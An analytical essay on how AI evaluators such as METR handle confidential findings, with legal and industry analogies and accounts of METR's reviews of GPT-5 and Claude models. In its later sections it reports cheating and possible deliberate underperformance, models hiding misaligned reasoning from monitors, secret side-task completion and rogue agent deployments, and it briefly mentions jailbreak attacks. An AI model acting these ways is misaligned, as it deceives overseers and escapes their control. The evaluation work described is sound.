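METR can discuss published safety policies freely while refusing all questions about unreleased models, as long as its choice of which questions to refuse doesn't depend on what it currently knows. It has to refuse those questions even when it has nothing to hide, and staff may find this hard. Suppose that when no developer has the capability, the researcher makes an exception one time in ten because an interviewer seems worried, and that when a developer does have it, she always refuses. Her refusals still reveal very little, raising the estimate that a developer has the capability from 40% to about 43%. But whenever she makes an exception, a listener who knows her habits can be certain that no developer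 has it.

When a researcher gives the same refusal to every question, the public loses information it could use. A hospital deciding whether to pay for better network security would probably act differently at 5% than at 61%. The researcher may know which figure is nearer the truth, but the hospital has to plan on 40%. She also can't correct a false rumour about an unreleased model, because people could then take her silence about the next rumour as a sign that it was true. If a developer's chief executive exaggerates or plays down what the company's next model can do, she must respond as she would to an accurate claim. This leaves public debate about unreleased models to people who have not seen them and to developers, who choose what to disclose.

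These drawbacks are easier to accept for interview remarks than for everything an evaluator publishes. METR can refuse to discuss an unreleased model on a podcast and still report on it officially later, once it has agreed with the developer on what to withhold.

### Silence taken as reassurance

Most silences occur when an evaluator publishes nothing about a model, not when it refuses to answer a question. People then conclude that the evaluator found nothing wrong, but this is justified only if it examined the model properly and was free to report problems publicly.

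Suppose a new model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and an evaluator would publicly warn about nine out of ten dangerous models and never about a safe one. If the evaluator says nothing, the chance of danger falls to about 1%. But if a contract forbids it to warn anyone, the chance stays at 10%, and people who don't know about the contract will underestimate the danger by a factor of about nine. If an evaluator would stay silent whatever it found, its silence reveals no secrets, but it also gives no one a reason to think the model is safer.

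After METR's early work on GPT-4 and Claude, some people believed that it was an auditor or was about to become one. METR tried to correct them in 2024, explaining that it had been running informal pilots and research collaborations, and that nobody had formally expected the results to affect decisions about releasing the models. METR staff later said in an online discussion that they had wanted to dispel the belief that METR officially oversaw all the labs and would tell the public if anything really worrying was happening. They were also concerned about "safety-washing", in which a developer looks safer than it is because of its association with a safety organisation.

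METR could clear this up just by explaining how limited its role and access had been, without disclosing any test results. An evaluator can usually make a general statement like this before it receives any secrets, and so without revealing any.

METR's silence about some developers had become more informative by 2026, because it had by then published its criticism of Anthropic's risk report, showing that it can publicly fault a named developer's safety argument. Readers still can't infer much from the absence of a review. METR's list of past partners shows which companies it has worked with, but not which of their models it has examined.

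### Epoch AI and FrontierMath

In November 2024, Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures progress in AI, announced FrontierMath, a set of difficult, unpublished mathematics problems for testing AI models. It did not tell readers that OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath. In December, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had scored slightly over 25% on the problems, while earlier models had scored less than 2% (Fortune, 2025).

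Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later set out the arrangement. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It had access to the problems and solutions, except for a set of 50 that Epoch was still finalising. OpenAI would receive those 50 problems without the solutions, so that Epoch could test models on problems whose answers no developer had seen. Epoch was free to test any company's models on the problems and publish the results.

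The contract required Epoch to get OpenAI's permission before publicly disclosing OpenAI's involvement. Epoch asked before the November announcement but received permission only shortly before the o3 announcement. It then updated its paper and announced the partnership, but did not explain who owned the problems or who could see the solutions. Those details became public in January 2025, after an Epoch contractor complained in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

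Meanwhile, people had made assumptions about what they hadn't been told. According to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, most contractors probably believed that the problems and answers would stay fully private and that only Epoch would run the test. This was the contractor's impression, not a survey result. The post also quotes a November 2024 Ars Technica article that made a similar assumption, saying the problems were unpublished "so that AI companies can't train against it".

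Fortune wrote that OpenAI had apparently told Epoch not to tell anyone about the funding until the day o3 was unveiled. Epoch said the restriction was narrower and that it could tell the mathematicians who wrote the problems that an AI company was sponsoring the work. It told some of them but not all. OpenAI's contract therefore explains why the public did not know the sponsor's name, but Epoch was responsible for leaving many contributors unaware that there was a corporate sponsor.

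The silence does not show that o3's score was wrong. Epoch said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train its models on the problems, and Epoch's lead mathematician believed the score was legitimate, although Epoch had not yet verified it independently. But a reader who knew about OpenAI's access could have treated the score more cautiously until Epoch tested o3 on problems whose solutions OpenAI had not seen.

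Epoch's silence was also harder to notice than a refusal to comment. When an evaluator says "no comment", people know they are missing something, but in November 2024 few readers would have thought to ask who had funded FrontierMath. One forum reader later suggested asking Epoch whether it had any undisclosed funders and letting it answer "yes", "no" or "can't reply". This would help, but "can't reply" would amount to a yes, because an organisation with no secret funder could say no. A contract that hides a sponsor's existence can therefore force an evaluator to choose between breaking the contract and misleading people. Epoch has since promised to disclose sponsorship and data access from the start, which avoids that choice.

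### Results without names

An evaluator that is not allowed to discuss a particular developer can sometimes publish its results without the names. The UK's AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, did this in May 2024. Its *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI* reported tests of five publicly available models under the names Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow. The institute gave each developer the detailed findings on its own model.

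This worked well for findings that applied to every model. When the institute used simple attacks to get round the models' safeguards, all four models in those results answered almost every harmful question at least once in five attempts. Readers could conclude that safeguards were generally weak without knowing the models' names.

The models' names mattered much more where their results differed. Without any attack, Green complied with up to 28% of the institute's private set of harmful questions, while most of the other models complied with relatively few. Purple and Blue completed 20–40% of the software and other computer tasks that would take a human expert less than an hour, while Green completed less than 10%. A company choosing a model for its customers could not use these results because it could not tell which product was Green. Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety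 results* (2024) also pointed out that readers did not know whether the institute had tested the latest versions.

Colour names may also fail to conceal the developers. Each developer could presumably recognise its own model from the detailed findings it received, leaving only four to guess. Some of the tests used public questions, so an outsider could have run them on the likely candidates and compared the scores. The risk would be greater with unreleased models, since an unusually high score might reveal that some developer had made a breakthrough, even if nobody could tell which one.

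The AI Security Institute now publishes reports on named models. A 2026 listing includes an evaluation of the hacking abilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which the institute describes as one of the strongest models it has tested on such tasks. GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of the institute's simulated multi-step cyberattacks. Readers can connect these findings to a product they know, but they may also notice when a competing model has no report. They cannot tell from the list whether the institute never tested that model, has not finished, or has agreed not to publish.

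## How law, finance and laboratory testing treat similar statements

Lawyers, testing laboratories, banks and government agencies hold other people's secrets, as METR does, so their rules are a closer comparison for METR's than the limits on outside critics are. Critics who have never had confidential access to a developer can say far more about it than METR's staff can. For example, a columnist may call a developer reckless after one incident, and a blogger may write that no lab is close to some capability. In the United States, the main limits on such critics are defamation law, the contracts that come with a product, and the terms of service for AI models.

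### Defamation law

In 1970 the magazine Consumer Reports reviewed the Bose 901 loudspeaker and wrote that instruments heard through it tended to wander "about the room". Bose sued the publisher, Consumers Union. The trial judge found that the sound had moved along the wall between the speakers, not about the room, and ruled for Bose. Consumers Union won on appeal, and the Supreme Court upheld that result in 1984. The Court required appeal judges in such cases to decide for themselves whether the evidence proved "actual malice", according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Bose Corp. v. Consumers Union of United States, Inc.*

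In a 1989 libel case, the U.S. Supreme Court restated the test for actual malice. A public figure must prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Despite the term's name, it has little to do with spite. A reviewer who describes a sound badly does not meet this test. But not every product review may get this protection. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, Bose did not contest the standard on appeal, so the Court never directly decided whether it covers them all.

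Where the actual malice test applies, speakers are not liable for honest mistakes, so in that respect the test is much looser than METR's demand for rigorous public evidence. It is stricter in one unusual case. A METR researcher might criticize a developer's safeguards, citing good public evidence, while knowing from confidential tests that the developer has since fixed them. She might satisfy METR's wording, because any reader could check her sources, but a court would ask what she actually knew, including what she had learned in confidence.

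Defamation law gives evaluators a reason to show their evidence. The Supreme Court explained in *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal* (1990) that an opinion can be defamatory if it implies damaging facts that the speaker has not disclosed. If a METR researcher says only, "I think this company is careless," listeners may well assume she knows something she hasn't disclosed. If she points to a test missing from a system card and says her opinion rests only on that, they can judge the opinion for themselves. She could also defend the remark in court without breaking a confidentiality agreement.

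### Contracts that forbid reviews

A company can try to prevent criticism through its product's terms of use. Network Associates, which sold McAfee antivirus software, put a notice on many of its disks and its download page. The notice told customers not to publish reviews without the company's consent or disclose the results of any benchmark test (a standard measurement of performance) without its written approval.

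In July 1999 the online magazine Network World Fusion published a comparison of six firewall products, including Network Associates' Gauntlet. The magazine had apparently asked for permission and been refused. Gauntlet did badly, and Network Associates protested, quoting its notice. New York's attorney general investigated and sued the company.

The attorney general won in *People v. Network Associates, Inc.* (2003), but on narrow grounds. The notice referred to "rules and regulations", while the licence agreement contained no restriction on reviews and described itself as the entire agreement. Justice Marilyn Shafer reasoned that customers might therefore think some outside law banned reviews, which made the notice deceptive. She prohibited the company from using that wording and ordered it to give the attorney general 30 days' warning before restricting the publication of tests or reviews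 again.

The judge did not rule that all such restrictions are invalid. Princeton CITP's *More on Court Tossing No-Reviews EULA Clause* pointed out that the court treated the clause as unenforceable without explaining why. The company had argued that bans on publishing benchmarks were accepted in the industry and submitted other firms' licences as evidence.

Congress later went further with the Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016, which voids most terms in standard-form contracts that bar individuals from reviewing a product. The Act covers only contracts that customers had no chance to negotiate, so it wouldn't help an evaluator that has negotiated a non-disclosure agreement. It also leaves companies free to protect trade secrets.

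### Terms of service and the proposed safe harbour

AI developers can discourage criticism through terms of service that never mention reviews. To test whether a model will help with a cyberattack, an evaluator has to ask it to, and the terms often forbid such requests. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) found in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that leading companies' terms prohibited independent tests for most of the sensitive flaws in their models. Companies had already suspended some researchers' accounts without warning or a chance to appeal. In informal discussions, researchers described colleagues who chose less sensitive subjects or shared their findings only with close contacts. These reports are weak evidence of how common the problem is, but the motive is plausible, since a suspended researcher also loses access for her other work.

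In a paper, Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers make two promises. Under a legal safe harbour, a developer agrees not to sue over good-faith research that follows its rules for reporting flaws. A technical safe harbour protects the researcher's account from suspension. A developer could let universities or nonprofits decide who qualifies, or give suspended researchers a proper appeal. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which published a summary by some of the paper's contributors, noted that both promises should hold even when the research exposes a company to criticism.

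OpenAI responded to an early draft by extending its existing protection for security researchers to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". Cohere allowed deliberate attacks on its models if researchers disclosed the flaws appropriately, but it made no explicit legal promise. Meta and Anthropic kept the sole right to decide whether a researcher acted in good faith, which makes a promise of protection much less useful to a researcher who plans to publish embarrassing findings.

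Researchers also sought an exemption from copyright law's ban on bypassing certain technical locks. The US Copyright Office rejected their request in October 2024, largely because it thought the obstacles came from the companies' control of their own platforms. In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) still listed safe harbours among the measures that policymakers and developers should introduce. It proposed protecting only auditors who follow established best practices, a condition that would suit an organisation like METR better than a lone critic.

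METR has its own agreements with developers, but these terms still affect its staff because independent researchers produce much of the public evidence that staff may cite. If those researchers avoid testing a model for a dangerous ability, staff have less to cite. METR itself may need the developer's consent to test how well a public model writes attack code.

### Lawyers and public records

Lawyers have a much stricter rule than METR's. The American Bar Association's *Confidentiality Obligations for Lawyer Blogging and Other Public Commentary* (Formal Opinion 480, 2018) interprets Rule 1.6 of the association's Model Rules. A lawyer may not reveal information relating to her work for a client, "whatever its source", unless the client consents or another exception applies. The rule covers even the client's identity, information in public court records, and information that everybody knows.

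If METR adopted this rule, a researcher who had tested a developer's model would need the developer's consent to mention even the model's published system card.

The bar association's main reason for its rule is that clients tell their lawyers more if they can count on silence. Evaluators can make a similar argument, because a developer will probably show more to evaluators who won't talk about what they see. Another reason for lawyers to stay silent is that they owe their clients loyalty. The law professor Lara Bazelon, quoted in the ABA Journal's *Lawyers have enhanced duty of confidentiality when engaging in public commentary*, said that a lawyer "isn't an objective public commentator" but the client's advocate. This second reason doesn't apply to evaluators, who are useful to the public only if they are not the developer's advocates.

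The Model Rules also distinguish between revealing information and using it. Rule 1.8(b) forbids lawyers from using a current client's information to the client's disadvantage, even if they reveal none of it. This resembles the origin test, the stricter reading of METR's rule. If a lawyer learned of a client's weakness in confidence and then searched public records for a way to attack it, she would be using the client's information even though her sources were public.

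Rule 1.9(c) makes an exception for former clients. A lawyer may use information against them once it has become "generally known", but still may not reveal it. The bar association's Formal Opinion 479 defines the phrase narrowly (abstract reproduced in Patently-O, 2017). Information is generally known if it is widely recognized by the public in the relevant area or by people in the client's industry. Its presence in a court file or a library is not enough. By this standard, the headline score in a famous model's system card might be generally known in the AI industry, but a figure in an appendix probably would not be. METR's staff may cite both, because METR cares whether readers can check a fact rather than how many already know it.

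Rule 1.6 bars lawyers from telling a client's story, even as a hypothetical, if a reader is reasonably likely to work out who the client is. An Illinois public defender referred to clients on her blog by first name or jail identification number, and her licence was suspended for 60 days. METR's codenames are meant to reduce the same risk of identification.

Not everyone accepts such a broad duty. In *Hunter v. Virginia State Bar* (2013), Virginia's highest court held that the state bar could not punish a lawyer for blogging about his clients' completed public trials, because this violated his right to free speech. The American Bar Association regards the decision as limited to its facts. The Minnesota State Bar Association's *Quandaries and Quagmires* (2018) criticized Opinion 479 for ignoring a more permissive approach to readily available public records in the Restatement, an influential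 summary of American law. *On the Absurdity of Model Rule 1.9* (Cicchini, 2015) notes that the Model Rules bind lawyers only where a state adopts them, which 49 states had done, often with changes.

The Restatement also allows a lawyer to keep and use what she learns about the law itself while working for clients. Evaluators need a similar rule, because no developer could reasonably expect a researcher who has tested ten unreleased models to forget what she learned about writing good tests.

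### Testing laboratories

Commercial testing laboratories do the work most similar to that of AI evaluators. A manufacturer sends a laboratory its product, perhaps before launch, and pays for measurements. Many laboratories follow ISO/IEC 17025, an international standard for competent and impartial testing. Clause 4.2 of its 2017 edition requires a laboratory to make legally enforceable commitments about all information it obtains or creates during its work. The information is confidential unless the customer has made it public or agreed to its release, and the laboratory must tell the customer before publishing any of it.

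The clause protects the laboratory's own results as well as the customer's documents. Without that protection, a manufacturer with doubts about a prototype might prefer not to have it tested. The clause also protects information about the customer that the laboratory gets from others, such as a complainant or a regulator. If information leaked to the press, the laboratory would still have to keep it confidential, because the customer would not have made it public.

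The laboratory standard is stricter than METR's comment rule for work on a customer's product. A METR researcher may rely on any public evidence about a developer that METR has worked with, including other people's tests. The laboratory standard is looser about other companies, because it does not stop a laboratory employee from making a careless remark about a company whose products she has never tested, whereas METR's rule covers all AI developers. Consumers Union avoided the problem in *Bose* by reviewing a product that was already on sale, much as METR does when it tests a public model without the company's involvement.

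ISO/IEC 17025 also guards against sweeping claims, which METR dislikes, by requiring laboratories to state in test reports that the results relate only to the items tested. If a laboratory adds opinions or interpretations, only authorized staff may issue them, and the laboratory must record their basis. METR could adopt that last requirement for interviews. A researcher who wrote down her public sources beforehand could more easily show afterwards that she had public sources for what she said.

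### Restricted lists and watch lists

A large bank may be advising a company on a secret takeover while its analysts publish opinions on the same company's shares. Since 1988, US law has required securities firms to have written procedures to prevent the misuse of "material" nonpublic information, meaning information that would matter to a reasonable investor. Banks therefore separate analysts from the staff who work on deals and keep two lists of companies.

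A bank puts a company on its watch list when it learns something important about the company in confidence. Only the compliance department and a few others see this list. Analysts outside the deal continue publishing, while compliance staff check their reports and the bank's trading. Once the deal is public, the company usually moves to the restricted list, which staff can see, and the bank limits or stops its research and recommendations. The watch list is secret because clients might guess the reason if the bank stopped its research as soon as secret talks began. People can make the same kind of inference when an AI evaluator suddenly stops commenting on a developer.

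American rules on research reports address the same danger. Rule 2241 of FINRA, the securities industry's self-regulator, requires analysts to disclose many conflicts of interest, except where disclosure would reveal material nonpublic information about a specific future deal.

Banks are stricter than METR with people who hold confidential information. An analyst whose bank has told her about a takeover normally cannot publish on that company until the takeover is public, even if she relies only on public sources. METR's rule lets a researcher comment on a developer while she is testing its unreleased model. Banks give more freedom to analysts who don't know about the deal. These analysts may tell clients to sell the shares and may even use minor nonpublic details, because the law restricts only material ones, whereas METR's rule has no exception for minor confidential details.

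METR could copy the watch list by having one person who knows about every confidential project check all planned comments on developers. Researchers would then not have to judge whether confidential information had influenced them. This would work less well at METR than at a bank, because a small organisation has few people who don't know about the confidential projects. Blocking a comment would also hint to the researcher that it touched on something confidential, so the reviewer would have to block some harmless comments too.

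### Official acknowledgement and press reports

The US government's best-known refusal to comment concerned the Hughes Glomar Explorer, a ship the CIA used in 1974 to try to raise a sunken Soviet submarine. Harriet Phillippi, a journalist, asked for records of the agency's efforts to persuade news organisations not to report the story, and the CIA would neither confirm nor deny that it had any. In *Phillippi v. CIA* (1976), a federal appeals court accepted that an agency could give such an answer in principle, but it required the CIA to justify its refusal publicly, in as much detail as possible, before a judge considered secret evidence.

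A secret that has appeared in the press can still be worth protecting, because foreign governments can doubt or ignore a newspaper story more easily than an official admission. In *Fitzgibbon v. CIA* (1990), brought by a historian studying the disappearance of a critic of the Dominican dictator Rafael Trujillo, the same court set out when an agency can no longer refuse to disclose information. The information requested had to be as specific as what had already been released and had to match it, and the earlier release had to be official and documented. A congressional committee's report did not count as an admission by the CIA.

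The government's approach to leaks is clearer and stricter than METR's published rule. METR's staff could apply the government's *Fitzgibbon* test when a newspaper reports that an unreleased model is good at hacking. If the developer then confirmed only that the model exists, a METR researcher who had tested it could mention its existence. She could not discuss its hacking ability, because the developer's confirmation was less specific than the newspaper's story.

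The government's approach requires less evidence than METR's rule, since an agency that does comment need not show the public any support for what it says. Unlike METR's rule, it also has a limit, because a uniform refusal to comment protects a secret only while some doubt about it remains. In *American Civil Liberties Union v. CIA* (2013), the appeals court rejected the agency's refusal to say whether it had any documents about drone strikes. The president and other senior officials had discussed the strikes publicly, so it was no longer plausible that the CIA had no interest in them.

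### Evidence before an advertising claim

Advertisers must have evidence for their factual claims, but they do not have to publish it. In a 1972 case about Pfizer's sunburn treatment Un-Burn, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) took the position that a company needs a reasonable basis for a factual claim about its product before making it. Under a policy statement the FTC issued in the 1980s, the amount of evidence required depends on the type of claim and product, the harm if the claim is false, the benefits if it is true, the cost of the evidence, and what experts consider reasonable. An advertiser that writes "tests prove" must have such tests.

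The FTC requires advertisers to have a reasonable basis for their claims because consumers assume they have one and usually can't check. An advertiser may keep its tests private, as long as it can produce them if the FTC asks. METR's rule is stricter, because the evidence must be both strong and available to the listener. A METR researcher with excellent but confidential results has a reasonable basis for a claim but no public substantiation.

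This difference can favour a developer in an argument. Suppose a developer advertises its model as the hardest on the market to misuse and relies on unpublished tests to support the claim. The FTC's rule allows this if the tests are good enough. A METR researcher who has seen the tests and thinks they are weak cannot mention them in an interview. She can say only that the developer has published no evidence for its claim, which is much milder than her actual view.

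### Who enforces the rules

Someone outside the organisation enforces each of these rules. A lawyer can lose her licence. An accreditation body can withdraw its recognition of a laboratory that breaks the standard, and financial regulators can fine a bank or bar an analyst from the industry. The FTC can take an advertiser to court. METR's comment rule is an internal policy, so METR decides what it means and whether a staff member has broken it.

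Developers can protect themselves to some extent by suing for breach of a confidentiality agreement or refusing further access, but the public has no similar remedy. If a METR researcher falsely told an interviewer that she was relying only on public information, no professional body could discipline her. If she refused to discuss something that was already public, nobody could do what Phillippi did and ask a judge to make her justify the refusal.

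Brundage and colleagues propose filling part of this gap with an accreditation programme for AI auditors and an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation, modelled on the board that oversees the accountants of US listed companies. Their main concern is the quality and independence of audits, but such a body could also set rules for what auditors say about the companies they have examined.

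## How conclusions drawn from confidential evidence are published

METR's staff may use only public information when they comment on a developer, but METR's official reports often use evidence that readers will never see and so can't check. Readers also may not know how much control the developer had over the text. Since August 2025 METR has tried several remedies. It asks developers to confirm in writing the assumptions it relies on, gives its opinion of the passages they withhold, marks conclusions that depend on nonpublic evidence, and states whether anything important to its conclusions is missing. In 2026 it also published a report that the developers saw in draft but could not block.

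### The assurance checklist and the GPT-5 report

METR tested GPT-5 before OpenAI released it and published its report on 7 August 2025. Tests like these can go wrong in ways that an evaluator can't detect from outside. The model might deliberately do badly, or the developer might have undisclosed tools that make it much more capable. METR therefore gave OpenAI an assurance checklist of assumptions about the model to confirm or reject.

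METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says that OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its results were not misleading. METR also had an AI system review GPT-5's written reasoning. The review helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose, and revealed many cases of cheating.

OpenAI reviewed the report before publication. Sato later listed what METR had left out: further details and specific wording from the checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some background to an interim report that METR had given OpenAI on 1 August.

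The first two kinds concern the evidence METR used to show that its tests were sound. Readers knew that OpenAI had given assurances and that METR found them helpful, but not exactly what METR had asked. The wording matters because a developer could truthfully confirm that it never trained a model to hide its reasoning, even if its training had accidentally rewarded the model for doing so. The background to the interim report might have shown whether METR's view changed in the six days before publication. Sato's statement is the only evidence readers have that the omissions did not matter.

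METR was more open about its questions less than three months later, when it printed a similar checklist in full in its October 2025 review of Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage risk. Anthropic had to say whether it could confirm each of ten assumptions and briefly explain why. One was that nobody had trained the model in a way meant to silently reduce its dangerous capabilities. Another was that METR's access was good enough to get roughly the best performance that Anthropic had seen internally. METR also asked Anthropic to let its employees read the answers, presumably so that anyone who knew an answer was false could object.

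METR could not publish Anthropic's answers or say which assumptions Anthropic had confirmed. Readers of the review can judge whether METR asked good questions, but they must trust its account of the answers, and METR must largely trust Anthropic. METR was able to interview only one employee to check the answers.

Anthropic at first indicated that its training had put only negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. Such pressure matters because a model penalised for writing down bad intentions may learn to leave them out, which would falsely reassure anyone who reads its reasoning to check on it. When METR asked for more detail, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

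METR used the corrected answer in its published criticism. It argued that the model might have learned not to put misaligned reasoning into words, and it cited Anthropic's nonpublic answers as evidence of some training pressure against doing so. METR could not print the answers, but it could report the gist of one that weakened Anthropic's case. Anthropic later published information about the problem in the system card for another model.

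The episode suggests that a checklist is much more useful when the evaluator can ask follow-up questions. Anthropic's first answer was probably an honest mistake, but if METR had recorded it without questioning it, the mistake would have supported a conclusion about safety.

### Anthropic's redactions in the pilot report

Anthropic's pilot report assessed the risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions Claude Opus 4 or 4.1 might take on its own that could contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. On 20 August 2025, Anthropic gave a small team at METR an unredacted draft that showed the passages it proposed to withhold and their replacements. It asked METR to comment publicly on both the argument and the redactions without revealing anything confidential.

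METR judged the redactions against four criteria: their scope, their justification, whether they struck a reasonable balance, and whether they were material.

METR described in general terms what Anthropic had removed, to show the scope of the redactions. The passages concerned how Anthropic filters training data and trains its models, how the models differ from one generation to the next, and how far its internal research has progressed. Anthropic had said publicly that it removed material to prevent misuse and protect commercially sensitive information. METR agreed that the passages fell into those two categories and that publishing them would plausibly have helped competitors.

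The balancing test weighs the developer's legitimate interests against society's interest in transparency. METR's impression was that publishing any of the passages would have done little for transparency or safety, or even caused harm.

A redaction is material if it bears on METR's substantive disagreements with the report. Materiality is the most useful criterion for readers, because it helps them judge whether the missing text could change their view of the argument. METR found two pieces of withheld information material to its assessment: an estimate of how much more effective computing power Anthropic had used to train Opus 4 than an earlier model, and details about how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4.

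METR recommended that Anthropic summarise this information. The published report stated that Anthropic had shared the estimate and the details with METR, but omitted the figures. METR wrote that it agreed, "based on redacted information", that the low risk also applied to Opus 4.1, but that it could not directly verify the computing estimates. A reader who accepts the conclusion about Opus 4.1 is therefore trusting METR to have interpreted the information properly and Anthropic to have supplied it accurately.

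Anthropic marked each redaction where it occurred, and METR confirmed that the markings were accurate, so readers can see which arguments have gaps. Readers can also compare Anthropic's stated reason for a redaction with the surrounding text, though they can't determine this way whether the reason is true.

Readers learned less about how METR's own review had changed. An earlier version listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the published one listed 3 significant and 9 minor. Anthropic had addressed many of METR's points by improving its report, which is a good reason to drop them. But METR published only the totals for the earlier version, so readers couldn't tell which criticisms METR had dropped.

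Their non-disclosure agreement also gave Anthropic the right to review METR's text before publication. METR understood informally that the review was meant to prevent leaks, not to approve METR's conclusions. Anthropic made no changes.

### Marked conclusions in the Opus 4.6 review

METR was more open about the criticisms it dropped in its next sabotage review. Anthropic shared its report on Claude Opus 4.6 on 11 February 2026, received METR's draft review two weeks later and sent back a revised report on 3 March. METR published its reviews of both versions. An appendix to the second, *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, describes each issue that METR removed after Anthropic's revisions, including two significant ones. METR recommends reading the first review because it covers the original report.

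Anthropic withheld five passages from the public version, and METR judged them by the same four criteria. Anthropic had labelled four of the redactions as protecting intellectual property, but METR found that one of these contained only commercially sensitive information. Anthropic had labelled the fifth as public safety, and METR suggested adding "operational security" to that label. METR thought publishing any of the five passages in full would have some downside for Anthropic and would not much improve the public's understanding of the risk. But it said Anthropic could release some information from one of them with little downside.

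These criteria cover only information that a developer includes in a draft report and then redacts. METR asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions about the report, and some of what it learned never appeared in any version. METR did not review whether Anthropic should have included that information. A developer could therefore avoid review of an awkward fact by leaving it out of the report from the start.

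METR partly made up for this by marking where redacted text or private correspondence had influenced its opinions. Some of these marks are quite informative. For example, Anthropic had used an AI scan to look for training environments that might reward a model for seeking power, and METR originally considered the information about this scan significantly inadequate. Anthropic then told METR more, including that the scan had failed for 4% of the environments and that Anthropic had done a basic human review of those. METR downgraded the issue to a minor one and published the 4% figure, so readers can judge the downgrade for themselves.

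In another case, readers were given much less information. Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was less likely than earlier models to refuse to help with AI safety research. METR first objected that this was weak evidence because Anthropic hadn't analysed the cause of the change. Anthropic then explained the cause privately. METR withdrew the objection but did not publish the explanation, so readers know only that METR was satisfied.

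METR also used the marks to disclose a weakness in Anthropic's evidence. Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was much better than its predecessors at secretly completing a suspicious task alongside its normal work. Anthropic then told METR that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model had probably done worse than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model's ability to act in secret, but slightly more inclined to expect uncaught problems in Anthropic's other experiments. So an evaluator can publish an unflattering conclusion drawn from a confidential fact, at least when the developer allows it.

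Other criticisms in the review needed no mark because they relied on public evidence. Anthropic had written that none of 16 staff it surveyed believed that, with better tools, the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. METR pointed out that, according to the published system card, five of the 16 had at first said this was likely or already possible, and had changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. METR's general confidence also rested partly on the public fact that Opus 4.6 had been available for weeks without a major incident.

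METR said that the redacted information had not greatly influenced its conclusions, and promised to try to mark the passages it did affect. A sceptical reader can therefore ignore those passages and see how much of METR's argument is left. However, the marking may be incomplete, because researchers who have read a confidential document can't always tell how it affected their judgement of the public evidence.

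A conclusion marked as based on confidential evidence can also reveal some of that evidence. METR wrote, partly on the basis of private information, that the changes in scale and training between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 were plausibly large, so it thought the older model's good behaviour was not strong evidence about the newer one. A competitor would like to know how large those changes were. During Anthropic's review before publication, METR reworded its description of one minor issue, apparently this one, to reveal less about the changes. METR disclosed the rewording and said that none of its major conclusions depended on the missing information.

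Anthropic could also have vetoed the whole review, a power that METR said it wanted to remove from future arrangements. But METR was free to say publicly that the review was under way, so if Anthropic had used its veto, people expecting the review would have noticed that it never appeared. The freedom to disclose that a review is under way makes a veto more embarrassing to use, but it doesn't replace a right to publish.

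### How METR produced the Frontier Risk Report

The Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 assessed the period from 16 February to 16 March 2026. It covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together, so METR had to protect each developer's secrets from the other three as well as from the public. METR examined the developers' internal models and the information each developer supplied, then wrote a private report for each one. Each developer then decided which of its nonpublic information METR could disclose. METR used the approved information and public evidence to write the joint report.

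The developers thus approved facts but not conclusions. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", in which agents run on their own without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them highly robust.

A week before the planned publication date, METR sent the developers a courtesy draft and told them it was giving notice, not asking for approval. In response to their comments, it made minor edits for accuracy and added some information. A courtesy draft lets a developer point out mistakes before publication, but it also gives the developer a week to argue for gentler wording. Readers have to trust METR's description of its edits as minor. METR could make this easier to check by listing the edits, as it listed the issues it had dropped from the Opus 4.6 review.

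Developers could redact or anonymise any nonpublic information about themselves. The report therefore opens with a redaction summary statement, a notice of whether anything important is missing. METR wrote that, except where the report noted otherwise, "there was no additional redacted information that was important to our conclusions". If a developer had removed something important, METR could have qualified the statement or added a note in the text.

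The statement is helpful because METR has seen the missing material and the reader hasn't. But METR acknowledged that its judgement was subjective and that it had mentioned redactions only when it considered them highly relevant. It said the developers had removed several interesting details that supported its main claims, but it did not consider these removals important enough to qualify the statement.

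The phrase "important to our conclusions" also covers less than it may seem to. Suppose one developer monitored nearly all the work of its internal agents, another monitored very little, and both had this information removed. METR's conclusion about the four companies as a group might be the same with or without it. In that case the statement would be accurate, even though the missing information would matter to a business deciding which of the two developers to trust with its data.

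METR also let each developer withdraw silently, for any reason, until it had approved some of its nonpublic information for the report. This partly makes up for the developer's lack of an approval right, because a developer that disliked its private report could have stayed out of the public one, even though it could not have changed METR's conclusions. Readers who see four participants listed can't tell whether a fifth company started and then left.

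Silent withdrawals could make the industry look safer than it is. Suppose that 20% of developers have a serious gap in their monitoring, that half of these would withdraw after reading METR's private report, and that no others would. The share with a gap among those that remain would be:

(0.20 × 0.50) / (0.80 + 0.20 × 0.50) = 0.10 / 0.90 ≈ 11%

Anyone who assumed the remaining developers were typical would think such gaps were only a little more than half as common as they are. METR could guard against this by saying how many developers began the exercise, but there are so few large developers that people might guess which one left.

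METR described the arrangement as a pilot that was "not designed to provide robust accountability". It disclosed the silent exit and that it had held back in some of what it wrote, and it called for clearer standards on what developers should show to assessors and to the public. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists a second exercise, from August to October 2026, and proposes that developers help to publish, for example, analyses of their internal incidents and of whether their training might be suppressing signs of worse misbehaviour.

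### OpenAI's approval right over the GPT-5.6 Sol report

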